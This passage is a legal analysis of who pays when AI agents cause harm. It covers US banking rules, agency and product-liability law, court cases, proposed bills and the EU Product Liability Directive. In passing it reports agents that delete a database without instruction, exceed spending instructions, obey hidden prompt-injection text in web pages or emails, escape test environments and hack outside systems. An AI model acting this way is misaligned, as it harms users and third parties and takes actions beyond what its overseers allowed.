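Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects consumers who use debit cards, online bill payments and similar transfers. It generally does not cover wire transfers or business accounts, so it would not help a company like PocketOS. It probably would not help the homebuyer whose agent sent a $30,000 deposit to a fraudster either, if the money went by wire.

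A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But a customer who gives someone the means of access, such as a card or a password, is liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

This applies even when the person does more than the customer allowed. If a man lends his brother a debit card to buy groceries and the brother withdraws $4,000, the man bears the loss. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states this rule in its official interpretation. 송 notes that the interpretation uses relatives and co-workers as examples and does not mention AI agents.

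The customer keeps the protection when someone obtains a card or password from them by robbery or fraud, because the exception does not cover those cases. Carelessness does not remove the protection either, so writing a PIN on the card does not change the limits on the customer's losses.

The Act forbids any agreement that waives these rights. In 2021 guidance, the CFPB concluded that a bank could not rely on a contract term that removed a customer's protection because the customer had shared account information with a third party, although the customer might still have given the third party actual authority.

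The Act also makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must investigate, usually within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Citi cannot avoid that duty by refusing to investigate an agent's authority.

### What a $4,000 transfer costs the customer

Suppose a woman gives a household agent her banking password so it can pay her bills. A thief steals the password from the agent's supplier and uses it to send himself $4,000. If the transfer counts as unauthorised, her share of the loss depends on how soon she reports the theft after learning of it.

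If she tells the bank within two business days, she bears at most $50. If she takes longer, the most she can owe is:

min($500, min($50, A) + B)

A is the amount the thief takes before the two business days are over. B is the amount he takes after that and before she reports the theft, if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented it.

| What happens | Customer bears | Bank bears |
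|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, and she reports the theft within two business days | $50 | $3,950 |
| Unauthorised, and she reports late, but the thief took the money within the two days | $50 | $3,950 |
| Unauthorised, and the thief took the money after the two days but before her late report | $500 | $3,500 |
| Authorised | $4,000 | $0 |

In the third row, A is zero and B is $4,000, so the $500 limit applies. A customer can lose more if her statement shows an unauthorised transfer and she does not report it within 60 days. There is then no limit on her liability for later transfers that a report would have stopped.

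She therefore loses $3,950 more if the transfer counts as authorised than if it counts as a theft she reported promptly. The banks' wording matters so much because the loss limits never apply if every action by an agent counts as authorised.

### When a person is bound by what an agent does

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that in agency law, an agent's "actual authority" covers what the principal tells the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. It gives the example of an agent asked to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

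An AI agent cannot pay the extra $50, and its supplier has usually disclaimed responsibility for it. Riedl and Desai also note that a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control and knows that acting outside it can bring legal penalties. Software does neither, so the law has one fewer way to keep it within its instructions.

A principal who gave no actual authority can still be bound under the rule of apparent authority, if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A principal can also be bound by approving an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the goods an agent bought.

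Regulation E's definition mentions only actual authority, whereas the federal definition for credit cards also includes apparent authority. So if the agent had no actual authority for a $4,000 transfer, the bank can't rely on apparent authority, even if it received the correct password and had no reason to doubt it. It has to rely on the exception for people to whom the customer gave access.

### Whether an agent is a person to whom the customer gave access

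Suppose the household agent misreads a $400 bill and pays $4,000, with no thief involved. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so at first sight the exception does not apply and the customer should recover most of the money.

The bank has two good replies. It can argue that the relevant person is the company running the agent. If the customer typed her password into Muse, she arguably gave it to Meta, and she is liable for what Meta's system does with it even if the system exceeds her instructions. Or the bank can argue that the agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself, as she would have if she had typed an extra zero.

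To win, the customer would have to take the awkward position of persuading a court that the company made the transfer but that she never gave the company access. She cannot avoid this by saying that no person made the transfer, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer made it.

Her case is stronger if the agent found a saved password without permission, as the agent at PocketOS found a token, because she would not have given anyone access in any ordinary sense. But a court could still regard the agent as her tool, and then the source of the password might not matter.

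So for ordinary mistakes, the banks probably had the stronger case before they changed their terms. But treating the supplier as a person with access gives the customer one protection. Once she tells the bank to stop accepting the supplier's transfers, any later transfer by the agent is unauthorised and she owes nothing for it. Citi's new section does not mention this right, but it cannot remove it.

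### When someone hijacks the agent

Citi's clause on leaked passwords is much harder to defend. A thief who steals a password from the agent's supplier is plainly a person other than the customer, who never gave him access or authority. If Regulation E covers the transfer, it is very likely unauthorised, whatever Citi's agreement says.

The rest of the agreement shows why the bank's label cannot settle the matter. Section I treats any access with the customer's login details as "duly authorized", whoever uses them. Taken literally, that would include access by a burglar who found the password, even though federal law clearly protects the customer in that case.

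A harder problem arises when an attacker hijacks an agent without stealing its password. The attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may itself send the money.

| How the $4,000 leaves | Likely result | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a bill | Authorised | $4,000 |
| A thief steals the password and logs in | Unauthorised | $50, if she reports it promptly |
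| Hidden instructions make the agent pay the thief | Unsettled | $50 or $4,000 |

Existing law gives some guidance on the last row. A transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing her password and then makes the transfer himself, but generally not if he tricks her into sending the money herself, because she initiated it. A hijacked agent's payment falls between these cases, since the customer did not send the money and the attacker never logged in.

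A court might ask how much control the attacker had over the agent. If the attacker only changed the account number on an invoice, the agent was still carrying out the customer's task, much like an office assistant fooled by a forgery, and the customer would bear the risk of its mistake. If the attacker used hidden text to instruct the agent to drop its task and empty the account, it is more natural to say that the attacker made the transfer through the agent, since nothing the customer asked for could have authorised it.

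This distinction would be hard to apply without the agent's logs, which the supplier usually holds. The bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised, which should help the customer, but the bank may not have the logs either.

### Mistakes under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

State law deals more directly with software that acts for people. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law that Vercel's terms cite, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. According to the drafters' commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. This supports the banks' view that an agent is its user's tool, although state law cannot reduce Regulation E's protection.

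The Act also lets people cancel some orders made by mistake. Suppose a man orders 100 phone chargers from an online shop when he meant to order ten, and the website gives him no chance to correct the number. He can cancel the order if he promptly reports the mistake, follows reasonable instructions for returning the chargers and has not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

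This seems close to what users of AI agents need, but it covers only an individual's own mistake in dealing with someone else's program. If the man's agent orders the 100 chargers, his own program made the mistake, so he isn't covered. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. Its owner would have to rely on the ordinary law of contract and mistake, which gives less protection to someone whose own tool caused the problem.

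Even so, the rule's principle could apply to agents. The rule gives whoever runs an automated system a reason to let people correct mistakes before they take effect. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose agent buys things without giving its user that chance should have a weaker claim that the user must pay. Legislators would have to extend the rule, though, because its present wording does not cover such purchases.

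### The banks' case

A bank does not choose its customers' agents and cannot inspect how they work. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If banks had to refund every mistaken payment, a customer who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, and the bank would struggle to disprove the claim.

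The bank also could not easily recover the money from the agent's supplier, with which it may have no contract. It would have to spread the cost over all its customers, including those who never use an agent. 송 quotes a Citi spokesperson as saying that the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login details. It is reasonable for the bank to refuse to pay when an agent misreads a bill.

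Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American checking accounts pay 0.1 percent interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle money into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. According to Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security risks are still real, but this motive is a reason for regulators to examine an outright ban more closely than a rule about who pays for mistakes.

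### The customers' case

The customer may have no other way to recover the money. OpenAI tells users in its terms to raise a mistaken purchase promptly with their bank or payment provider. A Citi customer who did so might find that the bank considered the purchase authorised and that the agent's supplier had capped its liability at a few hundred dollars.

Banks also have more control than their terms suggest. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, so it can recognise at least some agents. Citi reserves the right to cut off any agent without notice, and in October it said it did not allow outside agents to log in. A customer could fairly ask why the bank let an agent in despite that policy and then charged her for what the agent did.

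A bank that recognises an agent could hold a large payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it by phone. Anthropic's experiment showed that people miss dangerous commands after dozens of approvals, but few households would have to confirm $4,000 payments to new recipients that often. The hold would also work if someone had hijacked the agent.

Robinhood, a US brokerage, gives customers more control. It keeps an agent's money in a separate account, lets customers set hard spending limits and provides a button that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood still makes the user assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". But a customer who puts $500 in the separate account limits the agent's losses to that amount, provided the agent cannot borrow or reach other accounts. Citi makes its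 customers responsible for monitoring agents, but its new section gives them no comparable way to limit one.

Giving an agent a password against the bank's advice is still a serious risk, and the customer should bear some of the consequences. The case for making her pay is strongest when the agent misunderstands a task she gave it and weakest when a thief uses a leaked password, because the bank is better placed than she is to spot an unusual transfer.

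### What regulators have said

Regulators have said very little in public. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the October restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents, but it declined to comment.

송 reported that by 21 November no US agency had taken a public position on the new terms, and no court or regulator seemed to have tested them. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

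Representative Bill Foster had already raised the problem in Congress in June. He asked whether the country had enough legal certainty for cases where an agent's payment "goes off the rails", according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

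Customers may struggle to bring those cases. Wells Fargo's May agreement sent most disputes to binding arbitration and waived class actions, and an arbitrator's decision does not bind courts in other cases. The CFPB could act without waiting for a lawsuit by adding an AI agent to the examples in its official interpretation, which already explains what happens when a relative or a co-worker misuses a customer's card. It would also need to say who initiates a transfer when an attacker has taken over the agent.

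## Garcia v. Character Technologies and American product liability

Regulation E limits how much a bank customer can lose to a thief, but no comparable federal law protects everyone harmed by an AI product. These people rely mainly on product liability, the state law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. It covers people who have no contract with the supplier, and it overrides disclaimers in cases of bodily injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of an AI chatbot.

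### The case against Character.AI

People use the Character.AI app to chat with bots that play celebrities or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to depend on a bot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He left his basketball team and spent more time alone. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the bot.

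Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, that the defendants were negligent, and that they had misled users into thinking the characters were real people. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway's order did not establish that the app caused Setzer's death.

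Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that strict liability in Florida applies only to products. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so the maker of a violent video game is not strictly liable when a player copies the violence. Conway separated what the bots said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and imitated human habits such as pausing to type. Conway let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from design defects like these.

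The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product. This reasoning fits AI agents better than chatbots. When an agent deletes a folder or closes a repair report, the harm comes from what the software did, and a supplier would find it hard to argue that it came from an idea the software expressed.

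Under Florida negligence law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it if the company is "in a position to control the risk". Conway found it sufficient that Garcia alleged the defendants had released the app despite knowing its dangers. The claim did not require them to have had any control over Setzer himself. The consumer terms for AI agents, by contrast, make the user responsible for every action the agent takes, regardless of who could have prevented it.

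Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway still allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the underlying model and provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. On this reasoning, a model supplier that helps a customer build an agent is more exposed to liability than a volunteer who posts a free framework online. But a component maker that does not help build the final product can also be liable if its component is defective and causes the harm.

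The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the bot's output was speech, but the defendants could have raised the argument again later. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The case ended before a jury heard it. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

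Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* cites it as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. Goldman's caution seems right, because other courts need not follow one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it.

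### Why disclaimers fail when someone is hurt

In the 1960s, American courts stopped letting manufacturers disclaim responsibility for injuries. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth, and ten days after delivery the steering failed while his wife Helen was driving. The contract promised only to replace defective parts. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit and let Helen sue, although only her husband had signed the contract. The big American carmakers all used the same warranty, so a buyer could not get better terms from a competitor. Buyers of AI agents are in much the same position, since the liability caps in the main suppliers' consumer terms barely differ.

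Three years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California Supreme Court stopped requiring a contract. William Greenman's wife had given him a power tool, and it threw a piece of wood that hit him in the forehead. The court held the manufacturer strictly liable, meaning that Greenman had to prove a defect but not carelessness. Because the manufacturer's duty came from tort law and not from a sale, it could not define the scope of that duty by contract.

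The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, gives the modern rule in section 18. Disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for "harm to persons" from a new product. The Restatement is not a statute, and Florida still relies on an earlier edition, but sellers cannot disclaim strict liability to consumers under that edition either.

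An injured person still has to prove a defect. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that is hard to apply to AI agents because few people know what to expect from them. Others require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an agent, the alternative might be a delay before permanent deletions. A supplier that already has such a delay in one product would struggle to argue that it is impractical in another.

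A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. The warnings in a supplier's terms may help it defend against such a claim. As Conway noted, plaintiffs cannot blame their injury on the wording of a warning they never read, or on the lack of a warning about a risk they already knew. But a warning usually does not excuse a dangerous design that the maker could reasonably have improved, for example by adding a delay before an agent deletes files.

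### An injured visitor, a deleted database and a wrong flight

Section 18 protects people from physical harm, but most losses AI agents have caused so far are financial. The economic loss rule generally bars tort claims for such losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of their faulty turbines. The turbines had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the companies had only the remedies in their contracts. It reasoned that businesses can negotiate over who bears the risk that a product will not work, whereas nobody can sensibly bargain over an injury beforehand.

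Suppose three things go wrong in the United States. A property manager's repairs agent closes a report about a rotten balcony, and a visitor falls and has $200,000 in medical bills. A coding agent deletes a small firm's customer database, which costs $60,000 to rebuild. A shopping agent books a man a non-refundable $900 flight in the wrong month.

| | Injured visitor | Deleted database | Wrong flight |
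|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim against the supplier | Defective design or negligence | Breach of contract | Deceptive practices or breach of contract |
| Does the economic loss rule apply? | No | Probably | Yes, to tort claims |
| Can a disclaimer or cap limit the claim? | No | Usually | Usually in contract, less clearly for deceptive practices |
| Can the terms send the claim to arbitration? | No, because she never agreed to them | Yes | Yes |

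The visitor has by far the best claim. The supplier may argue that the manager misused the agent, perhaps by letting it handle safety reports against instructions. But suppliers must allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and a busy manager approving a batch of reports unread is easy to foresee. If a Florida jury put 60 percent of the fault on the manager and 40 percent on the supplier, the manager would owe the visitor $120,000 and the supplier would owe $80,000. An indemnity in the supplier's terms could then require the manager to repay the supplier's $80,000. Many courts enforce such a clause only if it clearly covers harm from the supplier's own fault.

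The firm's claim over its database depends partly on whether data is property, because the economic loss rule does not bar claims for damage to property other than the product itself. Courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona counted a computer system's loss of its programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court decided that software and data were not tangible property. Even if a court treated the data as property, that might not help the firm much, because section 18 covers only harm to persons, and a business's disclaimer may still bar a claim for property damage.

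Serious misconduct by the supplier could remove the cap. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property, though it can limit liability for ordinary breaches of contract. PocketOS would have needed evidence that a person at one of its suppliers meant to cause the harm, since software cannot have the necessary intent.

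The traveller has lost only money, which state consumer protection laws often cover, so his most promising claim may concern the supplier's advertising. Garcia's claim under Florida's version of these laws survived, although she had to allege a deceptive practice, harm from it and actual damage. If an agent ignored the traveller's instruction to ask before booking, and the supplier had advertised that users were always in control, he could argue that the advertisement misled him. The supplier would call the phrase a general boast that no reasonable buyer would take as a guarantee.

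An arbitration clause could defeat the traveller's claim in practice, whichever side is right. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law lets companies require individual arbitration even in states that consider class-action bans unfair. Few lawyers would take a single $900 case. Garcia had a way to avoid her son's contract with Character Technologies because minors can generally cancel their contracts, but the traveller is an adult and lacks that option.

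### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

Two other cases concern businesses that let software deal with the public. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, as explained on a page the chatbot linked to. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

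In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the fare, plus interest and fees. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. The opposite assumption underlies terms of service that require users to confirm everything an agent does. The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt, unlike many customers of AI agents, had not agreed to supervise the chatbot.

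*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a representative. Federal anti-discrimination laws cover employers' agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject. Lin contrasted it with a spreadsheet, which only applies the criteria an employer gives it.

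In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to include applicants scored or screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

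The two rulings are compatible. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot on its own website and did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should reimburse the airline. Lin's ruling lets applicants sue the supplier without releasing the employers from liability. Her distinction between applying a client's criteria and taking part in the decision could matter for AI agents, which make many choices that their users never specified. But she was interpreting discrimination statutes that expressly cover employers' agents, and a firm whose database an AI agent has deleted has no such statute to rely on.

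### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on liability to regulate AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October a White House task force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

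Bessent's statement puts responsibility on suppliers, but the law he relies on is less clear. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, as saying that it is unsettled whether companies or users are responsible for what models do. A policy that depends on lawsuits also works only if people can bring them, and contracts probably prevent the traveller with the wrong ticket from suing. The administration's approach therefore suits the injured visitor much better than most users of AI agents.

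Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also opposes new laws for now. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, at an event on 25 September, criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. He argued that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody blames the tool. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety. The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

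Ferguson is right that calling software a tool leaves a person or company to answer for it, but the comparison doesn't settle which one. It fits software that does what its user tells it to, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted a database that nobody had told it to touch. Banks use the same comparison to hold customers responsible. Ferguson has also been reluctant to punish suppliers for what their customers do. As a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency withdrew the action under his leadership.

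### The AI LEAD Act and its rivals

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a more direct solution in September 2025. Their *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products under federal law, ending the argument over whether software counts. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they had taken all possible care.

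The bill also defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would no longer stop a claim over a deleted database or a wrongly booked flight. The injured party would still have to prove a defect. For design claims, that usually means showing that a reasonable alternative design was available. But a court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, such as a stop button failing to stop the agent.

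Section 201 would bar developers from including contract terms that waive any right, prohibit "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability for harm the Act covers. Such terms would be unenforceable. This would probably invalidate arbitration clauses, class action bans and blanket disclaimers. Some liability caps might remain enforceable because the bill does not define an unreasonable limit. A court could accept a negotiated cap of $5 million between two large companies and reject a $120 cap on a homebuyer's $30,000 loss.

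Under the bill, people and firms that use an AI system would be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Using it as the developer intended would not count as either. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the user could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. That could be harsh on a small business that used an agent from a foreign company. The bill also does not exempt volunteers who publish free software from its liability rules.

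Congress has not acted on the bill, which PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed as introduced at the end of August 2026. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, which may be unfair to companies that set their prices under the old rules.

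Several newer proposals are narrower or take different approaches. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, and operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something criminal for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The bill would help a company whose systems an agent attacked, but not one whose own agent made a mistake.

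Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would help third parties, such as the tenant or the visitor, more than the user who accepted the terms.

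Other drafts combine duties for AI companies with limits on state law. One from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft Great American AI Act of June would override state rules that specifically regulate how companies develop models (DLA Piper, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Because product liability is mostly state law, a broad override could remove the claims on which Bessent wants to rely. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states offer stronger protection.

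### Whether suppliers should face stricter liability

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Much of the argument for strict liability concerns what an injured person must prove. To prove negligence, the injured visitor would need the supplier's records of how it tested its agent and which warnings it ignored. Under strict liability, she could focus on what the product did. The supplier is also better placed to prevent the injury and spread its cost than a visitor who had never heard of the agent.

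Most Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Goldman raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That seems unlikely for bodily injury, because makers of cars and power tools have faced strict liability for decades and still sell their products. Small suppliers can object more convincingly that stricter rules could leave customers with fewer suppliers, because a large company can insure itself or absorb a $200,000 judgment that would bankrupt a start-up.

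It is also unclear what would count as a defect in an agent. A car's brakes should work every time, but no supplier can make an agent that never misreads an email, and an agent that errs once in 10,000 tasks may do better than the person it replaces. If courts treated every error as a defect, suppliers would in effect insure their customers against all of an agent's mistakes, but if courts required proof of a better design, strict liability would differ little from negligence. Controls offer a clearer standard, because a spending limit or a stop button has a definite function and a court can tell whether it worked.

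The case for strict liability is weakest for purely financial losses, which can spread much further than injuries. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the rental firms' customers may have missed flights or hotel reservations. A supplier could not estimate the total in advance or charge for it. The AI LEAD Act would count all these losses as harm, and courts would have to decide which were too remote from the defect. A consumer's own loss is easier to limit, since the supplier knows its customers and can ask how much money each wants the agent to control.

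## The EU Product Liability Directive and unfair contract terms

The European Union has already adopted much of what the AI LEAD Act proposes for the United States. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care, and it counts software as a product. But it protects only people, not companies, and only against certain kinds of loss. For other losses, consumers must rely on contract law and an older directive about unfair terms.

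The Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

A directive binds the member states, which must write it into their own law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve other states had drafts, and those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were before parliament. France and Ireland were among seven states without a published draft, and five more, including Spain, had made no visible progress. These delays matter because a person generally cannot rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a company. If a state misses the deadline, the most its courts can do is interpret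 existing law in line with the Directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

### Liability for as long as the supplier keeps control

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had sold the product. That defence is reasonable for a ladder that rots in its owner's shed, but it makes much less sense for an agent whose supplier can replace the model after the sale.

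The new Directive keeps this defence but removes it for defects in software, updates and connected digital services within the manufacturer's control. It also removes the defence if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a component or update, or if it can supply updates. A company that runs an agent as a subscription service can always supply updates. The suppliers that Pandit and colleagues studied reserve the right to change their services without notice, and under the Directive they remain liable because they have that power.

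This is control over the product, not over each thing it does. An injured person therefore doesn't have to show that anyone at the supplier could have stopped a particular deletion. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A supplier would find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for what its agent does autonomously.

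A supplier's control does not extend to everything a user connects to its agent. If the supplier presents a booking service as part of the agent, it shares responsibility for defects in that service, but merely making the connection technically possible is not enough. However, a court must consider how other products will foreseeably affect the agent, so a supplier could not ignore the risk that its agent would find a password that gives broad access in a connected folder.

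Agents already on sale before 9 December keep changing, so it is unclear whether the Directive applies to them. It treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A supplier that foresaw almost everything in its first assessment could argue that none of its updates qualified and that the 1985 rules still applied, under which it would have a better chance of arguing that software is not a product. A court might reply that an agent with a new model is a new product, and early lawsuits may well depend on this point.

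### Defects, warnings and inattentive users

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public can rightly expect. The Directive's preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. It also counts some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes caused by "a lack of concentration". After Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, a supplier can hardly claim that such inattention is unforeseeable. This weakens terms that tell users to confirm everything an agent does.

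What the public can expect from an agent is still uncertain, as it is under the similar American test. A safer later version does not by itself prove that an earlier one was defective, so a supplier can add a delay before deletions without admitting fault. Suppliers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product. Reed Smith reports that Finland plans to keep excluding that defence. Elsewhere, it would probably not help much, because so many accounts of agents deleting files have been published.

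The Directive is clearer than American banking law about who is liable when an attacker hijacks an agent. If the agent was defective, for example because it followed instructions hidden in a web page, the supplier owes the injured person the full amount even though the attacker also caused the harm. But the injured person's own negligence can reduce or eliminate the award.

### Access to the supplier's evidence

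Business customers often have no contractual right to an agent's logs, and consumers are rarely better off. Under the Directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The supplier may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form an outsider can understand. The court can protect trade secrets. If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective.

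A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A failed stop button seems comparable, but an occasional misfiled email does not. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if defects of that kind typically cause such harm.

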